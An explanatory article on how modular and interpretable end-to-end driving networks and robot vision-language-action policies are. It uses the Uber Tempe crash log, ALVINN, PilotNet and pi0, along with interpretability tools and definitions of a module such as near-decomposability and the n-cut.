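# Interpretable modules in end-to-end driving and robot networks

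## What is an end-to-end driving or robot network, and how can one look inside it?

An end-to-end network is a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs a movement, such as a steering angle, a planned path for a car, or the joint positions of a robot arm. Engineers train the whole network together, with the final movement as the target. The older way to build a self-driving car is the modular pipeline, a series of separately built programs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each program passes a defined output to the next, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. This output is called an interface.

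There is no sharp line between the two designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), counts a system as end-to-end whenever training tunes the whole mapping for the final driving output, even if the system produces maps or detected objects as intermediate steps. The label is therefore not enough to infer how much of a system a person can read.

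### One braking decision in two designs

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car ran a modular pipeline that logged the output of every stage, so the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the car's decisions to within a fraction of a second.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
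|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar, a laser range sensor) | stationary | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane | emergency; braking held back for one second |
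| 0.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane | audible alert and a plan to slow gradually |

The software's readable stages let engineers diagnose and repair its faults, though they did not prevent the crash. Each time the object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted the path of the pedestrian walking steadily across the road. The designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Another rule suppressed hard braking for one second to guard against false alarms. Uber later changed the software to keep the position history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

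The lost position history also illustrates the standard complaint about pipelines, that their interfaces discard information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of the 3D boxes to which a pipeline usually reduces moving objects. A box with a speed attached does not record where a pedestrian is looking. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) adds that perception errors carry over into planning, and that a better prediction module does not necessarily make the car drive better.

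An end-to-end network in the same car receives a camera frame as a grid of numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. In symbols, a layer computes h′ = σ(Wh + b), where h is its input, W and b are the learned parameters and σ is the nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Engineers call them latent features because nobody assigned them a meaning in advance. The last layer outputs a planned path, for example the car's position at each half-second over the next few seconds.

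The engineer can record all of this. If the points of the path stay evenly spaced, the car is not going to brake, and a separate program can check the path for collisions. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage of paths over raw steering and throttle commands. But none of the recorded numbers is labelled "bicycle" or "stationary". The features may have contained no trace of the pedestrian, or a trace that the later layers did not use, or they may have amounted to a forecast that she would stop. These faults need different repairs, but the engineer cannot tell them apart from the recording alone.

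Engineers can also make only part of a driving system learned. *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes three steps: replace the hand-written planner with a learned one, then learn perception as well while keeping an interface between the two, and finally merge everything into one network that represents lanes and traffic lights only implicitly in its features. Autoware's developers acknowledge that the merged network is hard to debug and validate, and they propose pairing it with separate safety perception and a "guardian" module that cross-checks its output. Version 2.0.0 still launches the rule-based pipeline by default.

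### From 29 hidden units to vision-language-action models

The earliest of these networks, a road-following network described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), was small enough to inspect by eye. It had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs. The inputs were a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 laser range finder image and one unit for the relative brightness of the road. Forty-five of the outputs represented turns, from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, the network steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

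Pomerleau drew the weights of individual hidden units and interpreted them. In a network trained on roads of one width, some units responded to a road at one position, and others to a road at any of two or three positions. When the training roads varied in width, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. So even with 29 units, one unit could have several meanings, and what the units responded to depended on the training data as well as on the task.

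NVIDIA's PilotNet applied the same idea on public roads. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of 9 layers and about 250,000 parameters to turn the image from one front camera into a steering command. They used imitation learning on recorded frames from about 72 hours of driving, adjusting the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's steering and the human driver's.

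A known weakness of imitation is that careful drivers seldom drift out of lane, so recordings contain few examples of getting back. A small error can then lead to views unlike any in the training data, where the network's errors grow. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added shifted and rotated images to the training data, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

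The same team argued early on against readable stages, on the grounds that engineers choose intermediate targets such as lane detection partly because people understand them, and these targets are not guaranteed to produce the best driving. The team also found the outline of the road in the activity of the first two layers, though nobody had trained the network to detect it. A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), used saliency tests to estimate which pixels the steering depends on. The team could not say where feature extraction ended and control began, because training had not clearly separated them.

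Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested this argument directly on robot arms in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*. Their network had 7 layers and 92,000 parameters and turned camera images and joint readings into motor torques for a two-armed robot. They compared three versions of it. The first trained vision and control together. The second trained the vision layers beforehand to locate the target object, then passed their internal feature points to the controller. The third passed on only the target's estimated position, which a person can read, so the controller received no other information from the camera. When the robot inserted a block into a shape-sorting cube at the training positions, the first version succeeded 96.3% of the time, the second 70.4% and the third 0%.

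The drop from 96.3% to 70.4% reflects separate training, because those two versions share an architecture. The rest of the drop comes from narrowing the interface to a position, which was too coarse for many of the tasks. The position was accurate to about a centimetre, while those tasks tolerated errors of only a few millimetres. The position-only version did passably on hanging up a coat hanger, the one task that needed little accuracy. A finer readable interface might have reduced performance less, but the experiment did not include one.

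From 2023 on, driving researchers built modular end-to-end networks, which have named parts for perception, prediction and planning that are trained together. UniAD (2023) organised these parts around the final plan, and PARA-Drive (2024) ran them in parallel. In their survey, Guan and colleagues distinguish two uses of an auxiliary task such as detecting objects. The task may serve only to shape the features during training, after which engineers can remove its output, or the output may remain visible while the car drives. Even when the output is visible, the planner may not use it to make its decision. The newest driving systems in the survey add learned models that forecast the scene, or language models that reason about it.

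Robot research has moved to vision-language-action (VLA) models. Builders start with a model already trained on images and text and fine-tune it to produce movements. *π0* (2024) set out a layout that recurs in later systems. It adds 300 million new parameters, called the action expert, to an existing vision-language model, for a total of 3.3 billion. At each control step, the vision-language part receives the camera images and the instruction as a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that each represent a patch of image or a piece of text. The action expert starts with random values for the next 50 actions and refines them into a movement.

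The expert learns to do this by flow matching. In the usual form, a training program mixes a recorded block of actions A with random noise ε to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, for some τ between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. After training, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps.

The two parts exchange information through attention, the operation by which one token draws on others. In the successor model described in *π0.5* (2025), information flows only from the vision-language part to the expert. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) has a similar two-part design, and *Rho* (2026) keeps the robot's joint readings out of the vision-language sequence and feeds them to the expert. *π*0.6* (2025) goes further and blocks the expert's training errors from altering the rest of the model. Its expert has 860 million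 parameters and produces joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second.

π0.5 has separate weights for understanding and for moving, but they are not two cleanly separated modules. The expert that produces movement has access to the rest of the model's latent activations at every layer, and a person cannot read these directly. Models of this family also write out a sub-task in words. A person can read that text, but it is not a bottleneck, because the expert has access to the other activations as well.

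As of late 2026, this layout still dominates. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated housework contest, builds on π0.5, as did the top two entries the year before. For 14 tasks, the team instead used an agent running GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, which could solve some tasks that their trained policy could not.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

How good a driving network looks depends on how it is tested. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, which the car never follows. A program then measures how far this path lies from the one the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and has to handle the situations its own actions create. A simple closed-loop test of PilotNet shifted recorded video to match the network's steering. Whenever the virtual car strayed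 more than a metre from the lane centre, the test counted one human intervention, assumed to take six seconds. The score was the share of time without intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%.

The two kinds of test can rank systems very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares path error with simulator driving score, using published results for seven systems. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. With only seven systems, that is indistinguishable from chance. UniAD had the smallest path error and the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites an earlier demonstration that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration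 matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset.

Better open-loop scores exist. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a planned path against rules while the recorded traffic plays on without reacting:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving performance. They attribute the main exception, a system called SafeDrive, to excessive caution. Their figures only weakly support that explanation, since SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than two systems that outperform it in closed loop.

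Closed-loop simulation also has limits, because simulated traffic differs from real traffic and results depend on the scoring rules. One system scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another. Still, closed-loop tests can show differences between systems. In the same compilation, UniAD finished 16% of the simulated routes without an infraction, and the best newer system finished 71%. Path error alone is weak evidence that adding a readable part doesn't reduce driving quality.

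### Four tools for looking inside

Tests of behaviour examine only a network's inputs and outputs. To study what happens inside it, researchers mostly use tools borrowed from language-model research. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applied all four of the tools described below to VLA models, in more than 420,000 trial runs.

A **linear probe** is a simple formula, ŷ = w·h + b, that researchers fit to predict a known quantity y, such as the distance to the car ahead, from a layer's activations h. If it predicts well on new data, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Grant and colleagues could decode the instruction from the activations of the VLA models they studied, yet in four of five models the instruction had less influence than the camera view whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. A failed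 probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the layer may contain it in a form that no linear formula can pick up.

**Ablation** means disabling part of a network, often by setting its activations to zero, and observing how behaviour changes. It shows whether the network needs that part in the situations tested. When Grant and colleagues zeroed any single layer of a model called X-VLA, success fell to 0% on every set of tasks. This does not reveal what a layer computes, and success may have collapsed partly because later layers had never received such an input in training. A part can also contribute to the output even when disabling it does not harm performance. Pomerleau fed ALVINN a range-finder image with no obstacles in it and noticed no loss in road following, although the weights showed that range data did contribute to the choice of direction.

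In **activation injection**, researchers record a robot policy's activations during task A and write them over the activations at the same layers during task B. If the arm then performs A's movement, the copied activations were enough to produce it, which is stronger evidence of cause than a probe gives. The test doesn't show what the activations represent, because they carry information about the object, its location and the motion together, and researchers have to move objects around to separate these. Scoring also needs care, because the movement can resemble A and B about equally. Grant and colleagues set aside the time steps where this happened, which made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA.

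A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller network that represents a layer's activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, such as "gripper closing". Grant and colleagues allowed 64 active features at a time, from a dictionary four or eight times as wide as the layer, and matched features to 79 named concepts. The names are guesses until an intervention confirms them. A close reconstruction can still lose information the policy needs. When the researchers averaged the feature values over π0.5's 50 action tokens, the SAE still captured over 95% of the variance, but putting its output back into the policy cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%. The number of features also doesn't show how many parts the network has, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's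 size.

A part of a network counts as understood only if a person can say what it computes and use that description to predict what happens when someone changes the part. How many parts of a driving network or robot policy pass this test? If engineers force every decision through parts that pass, how much worse, if at all, does the car or robot perform?

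## What counts as a module, and when is a module legible?

Counting a network's modules requires a rule for where one module ends and the next begins. Engineers set these boundaries in a modular pipeline when they write separate programs, but finding them in an end-to-end network requires a definition of a module. Researchers use at least four definitions, which can give different counts for the same network.

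### Four definitions of a module

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) defined parts by the strength of the links between them. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with walls that insulate well between rooms and partitions that insulate badly between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. In Simon's table of heat-flow rates, neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 100, and cubicles on either side of a room wall at 1 or 2.

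Over a few hours, each room's temperature is almost independent of the others. Over several days, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. If a driving network were nearly decomposable in this way, one readable number, such as the distance to the car ahead, might summarize the thousands of activations that produce it.

Neuroscientists identify modules through selective damage. Their strictest standard is double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but spares B, and damage to another region impairs B but spares A. A one-way result is weaker evidence because A may just be more fragile than B. In a driving network, a double dissociation would mean engineers could disable lane keeping without harming braking, and vice versa.

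Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran this test on small recurrent networks they had trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Recurrent networks carry activity over from one time step to the next. The researchers compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks that used the nonlinear function tanh, most units contributed to both tasks, and disabling groups of units gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00.

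Saha and her co-authors then allowed parts to be mixtures of units. Suppose two units hold h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, where a is the position of the lane and b the distance to an obstacle. Disabling either unit harms both lane keeping and braking. But h₁ + h₂ = 2a and h₁ − h₂ = 2b, so the two quantities still lie along separate directions, neither of which matches a single unit. To find such directions, the researchers learned a matrix Q that converts the activations h into z = Qh, with one block of z for each task and a third block for everything else. They set one task's block to zero, converted back with Q⁻¹ and measured performance on both tasks. The score rose to 0.37 when Q could only rotate the activations, and to 0.47 when it could also stretch and skew them. Whether this network has two modules or none therefore depends on whether a module must consist of whole units.

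This score shows whether two chosen functions can be separated, but not how many modules a network has, because the researchers picked both tasks in advance. For larger vision and language models, Saha and colleagues mostly checked which inputs lie close together in each block, which is weaker evidence than measuring how damage affects the model's performance.

Software engineers define a module by its interface. A programmer can use or replace a module knowing only what it takes in, returns and guarantees. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a contract for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several classes. They split a classifier into smaller predictors and combine the outputs. The combination must agree with the original, except on a small share ε of inputs, near the decision boundary, where a slight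 change to the input changes the answer. The predictors must also differ enough from one another, and each must be clearly smaller than the whole, because otherwise several copies of the full network would pass.

The focus on boundaries suits driving because high accuracy on ordinary camera frames can hide errors where the right answer changes from "keep going" to "brake". Lee and colleagues found that language classifiers largely met the contract, but vision models often broke it. Steering angles and planned paths have no classes, so engineers would need to define boundaries for them differently. A predictor can meet the contract and still be illegible, because the contract does not require anyone to know what the predictor computes.

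In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor added the condition of encapsulation, which means that a module works from its own inputs and its own store of information, without access to the rest of the mind. A standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The knowledge that the lines are equal does not reach the visual process. Encapsulation can hold in only one direction. In the robot policy π0.5, information passes from the vision-language part to the action expert but not back.

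### Splitting by stage or by behaviour

A pipeline divides driving into stages. Most mobile robots in the mid-1980s also worked in stages. They perceived their surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and then acted. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), the roboticist Rodney Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. The lowest layer of his robot's control system kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places to explore. Each layer connected sensors to motors. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, and the lower layer kept working if the higher one failed.

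If the software is divided into stages, an engineer can look up where it predicted the pedestrian would go, as the investigators did after the Tempe crash. If it is divided into behaviours, she can look up which behaviour controlled the brakes. She might learn from the log that obstacle braking never became active, but not whether this was because the software misclassified the pedestrian or because it predicted the wrong path.

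A network of six units is enough to compare the two divisions by link strength. One camera input feeds a lane unit, which feeds the steering output. A second camera input feeds an obstacle unit, which feeds the brake output. These four links have weight 1. Two cross-links of weight e run from the lane unit to the brake and from the obstacle unit to the steering. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score such groupings with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

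n-cut = sum over parts of (weight of the links leaving the part) / (total degree of the part)

A unit's degree is the sum of the weights of its links, ignoring minus signs. A low n-cut means the parts have strong links within them and weak links between them. Here each camera input has degree 1, each middle unit has degree 2 + e, and each output has degree 1 + e.

In the grouping by behaviour, each chain has a total degree of 1 + (2 + e) + (1 + e) = 4 + 2e, and the links leaving it have a total weight of 2e. The n-cut is therefore 2 × 2e/(4 + 2e) = 2e/(2 + e). The grouping by stage puts the inputs and middle units together as "perception" and the outputs together as "action". The links between these two groups have a total weight of 2 + 2e. This equals the total degree of the outputs, so the action group contributes 1 to the n-cut, and the perception group contributes (2 + 2e)/(6 + 2e).

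| Grouping | n-cut | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By behaviour | 2e/(2 + e) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| By stage | 1 + (2 + 2e)/(6 + 2e) | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| By behaviour, with one shared camera input | (1 + 2e)/(5 + 2e) + (1 + 2e)/(3 + 2e) | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Behaviours score better than the engineer's stages at every value of e. Signals in this network run from camera to controls, so a border between stages cuts every route, while a border between behaviours cuts only the cross-links. A division into stages can score well if each stage has many strong internal links and passes only a few numbers to the next. Pipelines are structured this way, but ordinary end-to-end training does not require it.

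The score also depends on choices that don't affect how the car drives. Drawing the camera as one shared input instead of two raises the behaviour score from 0.10 to 0.61 at e = 0.1 (last row of the table). Rescaling the weights can change the score by a larger factor. If the middle units pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, an engineer can multiply the weights into them by 10 and divide the weights out of them by 10 without changing the network's outputs. At e = 0.5, this lowers the n-cut of the behaviour grouping from 0.40 to about 0.01. A low n-cut is therefore weak evidence of separate functions unless researchers first put the weights on a common scale.

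The other definitions can also be applied to the six units. If both middle units are equally active, disabling the lane unit removes 91% of the steering output's input and 9% of the brake's at e = 0.1. At e = 0.5 it removes 67% and 33%, so the damage is much less selective. By Fodor's definition, the two chains are not fully encapsulated at any e above zero, because each output draws on the other chain. An interface definition allows either division, as long as someone specifies everything that crosses the border, including the cross-links.

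### What makes a module legible

A network could satisfy all four definitions and still consist of parts that nobody understands. Legibility is a separate requirement, and it has no standard test. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it an ill-defined concept and relies on the three kinds of transparency that Lipton distinguished.

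A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that training reaches a unique solution. Decomposability is closest to what engineers want from modules, but the inputs to a driving network already fail to meet Lipton's definition, because a person can't learn anything about the road from the brightness of a single pixel. Engineers can only require intuitive explanations for parts deeper in the network, which might respond to a lane edge or a pedestrian.

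Lipton also warned that a part with a clear label can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight labeled "effect of vaccination" can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. A reader could wrongly take that weight as a measure of how strongly vaccination itself raises or lowers the risk. Labels on the parts of a driving network can mislead in the same way if a part's role depends on what the other parts do.

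Daniel Filan set a more demanding standard, mechanistic transparency, in a blog post that his research centre, CHAI, announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. The pseudocode can use large steps such as "detect cats", as long as each step breaks down into smaller ones, ending with pieces that a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour. Substituting the pieces back in should give the original network or a very close match. Filan ruled out trivial answers such as "apply the first 128 layers, then the next 128".

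*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay written partly in response, proposes a memory test instead. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, gives up all notes on it, then has to run it on new inputs with a pen and blank paper. Tree search, in which a program explores possible moves and their consequences, passes even if working through one example would take ages. A table of learned weights fails because no one could memorise it. One reader objected that a large decision tree, which many people consider interpretable, fails for the same reason. The reply was that only small trees count as interpretable.

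Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set three testable conditions for saying that a pattern of activations in part of a network represents a property, such as "pedestrian ahead". The activations must carry information about pedestrians, which researchers can check with a probe. The network must use this information, which they can check with ablation. Researchers must also be able to cause a mistake on purpose. If they inject the pattern from a scene with a pedestrian into an empty scene, the network should respond as if someone were there.

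Together these proposals suggest a working test with four parts:

- **Nameable:** a person can state in a sentence or two what the module computes.
- **Predictive:** the statement correctly forecasts the module's output on new inputs.
- **Causally confirmed:** when researchers disable or alter the module, the car's or robot's behaviour changes in the way the statement implies.
- **Small enough to check:** a person can verify the statement against the module's actual calculation, if necessary by breaking it into smaller modules that each pass the test.

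Uber's rule for discarding position history does well on this test. The rule is easy to state, it accounts for the wrong path predictions before the Tempe crash, and engineers could confirm that explanation by replaying the log with the history kept. The ALVINN unit that responded to the left edge of the road is small and easy to name, but Pomerleau identified it by reading its weights, which does not show that changing it would shift the steering as expected. The action expert in π0 has an obvious name, "generates the movement". An engineer can't predict from that name what the arm will do if she alters half of the expert's activations, and its 300 million parameters are too many to check by hand.

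None of the four parts of the test has a threshold. The transparency essay discusses a method that trains a network to behave like a small decision tree, and one reader asked whether agreement with the tree on 85 to 90% of cases is good enough. For a car that replans ten times a second, 90% agreement would leave an average of one decision per second unexplained. That might be acceptable for a general impression of how the car drives, but not for a guarantee about braking.

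### How the count depends on grain

Even with a fixed test of legibility, the number of modules depends on how finely one divides the network. Simon called the choice of where to stop dividing "somewhat arbitrary." In chemistry, for example, bonds within molecules have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds between molecules have about 10. A chemist who counts only bonds above a threshold just below 80 will treat each molecule as a separate part, but if she lowers the threshold below 10, she will treat whole groups of molecules as one part.

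NVIDIA's PilotNet could likewise be one module, "steers the car", or a handful, such as "finds the road" and "chooses the angle". It could also be about 250,000 modules, one for each parameter, and a robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters could be billions. The coarsest description fails the working test because it predicts very little. The finest description passes, because each multiplication has a name, a predictable result and a known effect when someone changes it, and anyone can check it. But an engineer can't use a list of a billion such facts to work out why the car braked. The test therefore also has to apply to the list as a whole, which people must be able to use to follow a decision from camera to controls.

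The n-cut doesn't determine the number of parts either. In the six-unit example, treating the whole network as one part gives a score of 0, the best possible, because no links leave it, while treating each unit as its own part gives 6, the worst. So researchers have to choose the number of parts before they look for the best grouping. Filan and colleagues chose 12 and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10, but not with 2.

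A more principled approach is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits. The total length has two components:

total bits = bits to describe the modules and their links + bits to correct the errors of that description

As the number of modules grows, the description of the system gets longer and its errors fewer. The total number of bits needed for the description and its errors is smallest at some intermediate number of modules, which might seem to settle how many modules there are. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a system has structure to the extent that someone can describe it in fewer bits than the raw observations.

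This rule gives a definite answer only after the engineer has chosen a precision. In the six-unit network, let e = 0.1, let the obstacle unit's activation range from 0 to 1, and suppose the cross-link from that unit to the steering takes 20 bits to describe. Leaving the link out produces steering errors of up to 0.1. If the engineer needs the output to the nearest 0.01, correcting such an error takes about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per camera frame, so including the link saves bits after seven frames. If she accepts errors of up to 0.2, she never needs a correction, and the shortest description consists of two independent modules. Even at the finer precision, the rule doesn't determine whether two linked chains count as two modules or one.

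The number of bits in a description depends on the chosen precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a saying from the field that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and an extended version adds that the measure of precision is a choice too. The number of bits also depends on the language of the description. A language without the word "pedestrian" needs a long definition in terms of pixels instead. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary program. One reader of the transparency essay suggested minimising a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which penalises descriptions that are short but slow to run.

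A short description may also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no clearer. If lane keeping and obstacle braking both rely on the same edge detector, the shortest description defines the detector once and uses it in both places. This saves bits, but the two behaviours then share a part. A shortest-description rule can therefore compare proposed modules at a stated precision and in a stated vocabulary, but it cannot determine a single true number of modules.

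### Would there be too many modules to understand?

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Filan's 2018 post with the more practical objection that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. Dai had once rewritten part of a compression program because he could not find a bug in it, and his version was clearer but slower. He guessed that a human-level AI trained only for capability would, once translated into pseudocode, have so many modules and interactions that no team of people could understand it. He thought training for both capability and clarity would be much harder, and perhaps impossible. He saw more hope for systems built from separately trained modules.

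Filan responded by proposing to find a fairly simple mathematical quantity that makes networks easier to understand, and to reward it during training. Another critic later doubted that anyone understands even a laptop mechanistically, although people designed it to be understandable. Filan replied that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them, and that nobody needs to understand every component at once as long as some people understand each subsystem and others understand how the subsystems combine. The critic also suspected that systems other than image classifiers would be even harder to understand. Filan disagreed and thought that planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down mathematically.

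Dai's objection depends mainly on the interactions between modules. Six modules form 15 pairs, and 1,000 modules form 499,500. If most pairs interact strongly, understanding each module separately achieves little. If the network is nearly decomposable, most pairs hardly matter. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and loses all unfinished work at every interruption. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long. Simon argued that evolution favours systems with stable intermediate parts for the same reason.

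Ordinary network training does not favor stable subassemblies in this way, because it adjusts all the weights together and an interrupted run can resume from a saved copy. Simon's argument therefore gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in a trained network. Experiments give evidence both ways. Even a network as small as ALVINN had units with mixed roles, whereas Saha and colleagues recovered partly separable functions from units that looked completely mixed. However, their small network performed two unrelated tasks. Steering and braking probably overlap more, since they share a road, a camera and a speed.

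The laptop comparison works well for systems that people designed, such as a modular pipeline, whose engineers chose the interfaces and can consult the specifications. An end-to-end network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had built one, as Filan's critic put it. Researchers first have to discover its subsystems, and errors in their descriptions will accumulate. If each description has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 94% for six descriptions and 37% for 100.

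Filan also answered that once engineers have a good description of a module, they can retrain the module to fit it more closely. The critic expected this to work poorly because simple descriptions of complex parts always leave something out. Retraining does no harm and makes the module more legible if the omitted detail is noise, but it makes the car drive worse if the detail was useful for driving. The two also disagreed about expense. The critic estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50 and that researchers had spent about $2.5 million in labour on understanding one. Filan accepted that even a hundredfold increase in cost would probably be too much, but he expected the cost to fall as researchers learned what to look for.

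His claim about planning has some support. Tree search, a planning method, can be written out on one page, while nobody has written a comparably short procedure for recognising a pedestrian. The failures that Lee and colleagues found in vision models also fit his claim about vision, although their successes were with language classifiers, not planners. But even when people can solve a task with a crisp algorithm, a network trained on that task may not learn the algorithm. A network that imitates human drivers may instead pick up a large collection of habits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this possibility, and they describe the whole field as depending on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

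Fodor thought that perception was largely modular but general reasoning was not, because almost any belief can bear on a decision. Driving involves both kinds of task. A rule for keeping a safe distance needs only the speeds of two vehicles and the gap between them. But deciding whether a person at the kerb is about to step out can depend on her gaze, a ball rolling into the road or a bus arriving on the other side.

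## How many modules do automatic methods find, and can a network be trained to have few?

Wei Dai objected to mechanistic transparency because a capable network might have too many interacting modules for anyone to follow. Several methods look for modules in a trained network without anyone specifying beforehand where they are. They group neurons by their connections, search for the weights that a particular function needs, or split all the weights into a sum of simpler pieces. Almost all of this work uses image classifiers, language models and toy networks. The evidence on driving and robot control comes mainly from researchers who built small or divided networks from the start.

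### Grouping neurons by their connections

Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with a low n-cut, the score for how much connection weight crosses the borders between groups. Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. The algorithm collects the absolute weights of all links in a matrix A and each neuron's total link weight in a diagonal matrix D, then forms

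L = I − D⁻¹A

If the network consisted of k completely separate pieces, L would have exactly k zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors would show which piece each neuron belongs to. Real networks don't separate completely, so the algorithm uses the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for each neuron and groups neurons that lie close together.

Filan and his co-authors set the number of groups, k, to 12 in advance, so the algorithm can't determine how many modules a network has. It can show whether the groups are better separated than they would be by chance. To test this, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of the trained network 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy.

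Their clearest results came from digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and then pruned of 90% of their weights. All five networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, on average 8.35 against 9.25. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a link leaves its group, when the group is picked at random and the link is picked from that group in proportion to weight. This probability is 70% in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffled ones. Training has moved some weight inside the groups, but most of it still runs between them. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

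Convolutional networks, the usual type for camera images, gave less consistent results. None of the small pruned ones that classified digits had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Large networks for classifying photographs had lower n-cuts than nearly all of their shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. In Inception-V3, only 24% of link weight runs between groups, almost the same as in its shuffled copies. Its designers built it from parallel branches, and shuffling within layers leaves these in place, so its low n-cut mostly reflects their design.

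Filan and his co-authors suspected that groups form when parts of a network can work independently. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, it had to give the last digit of the sum of two unrelated digits. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.92 in the first version, compared with 9.04 for shuffled copies, and 8.46 in the second, compared with 9.18. Two independent subtasks therefore produced clearer groups. Mixing two kinds of image in one training set did not, which is a reason to doubt that a network trained on both motorways and city streets would form a module for each.

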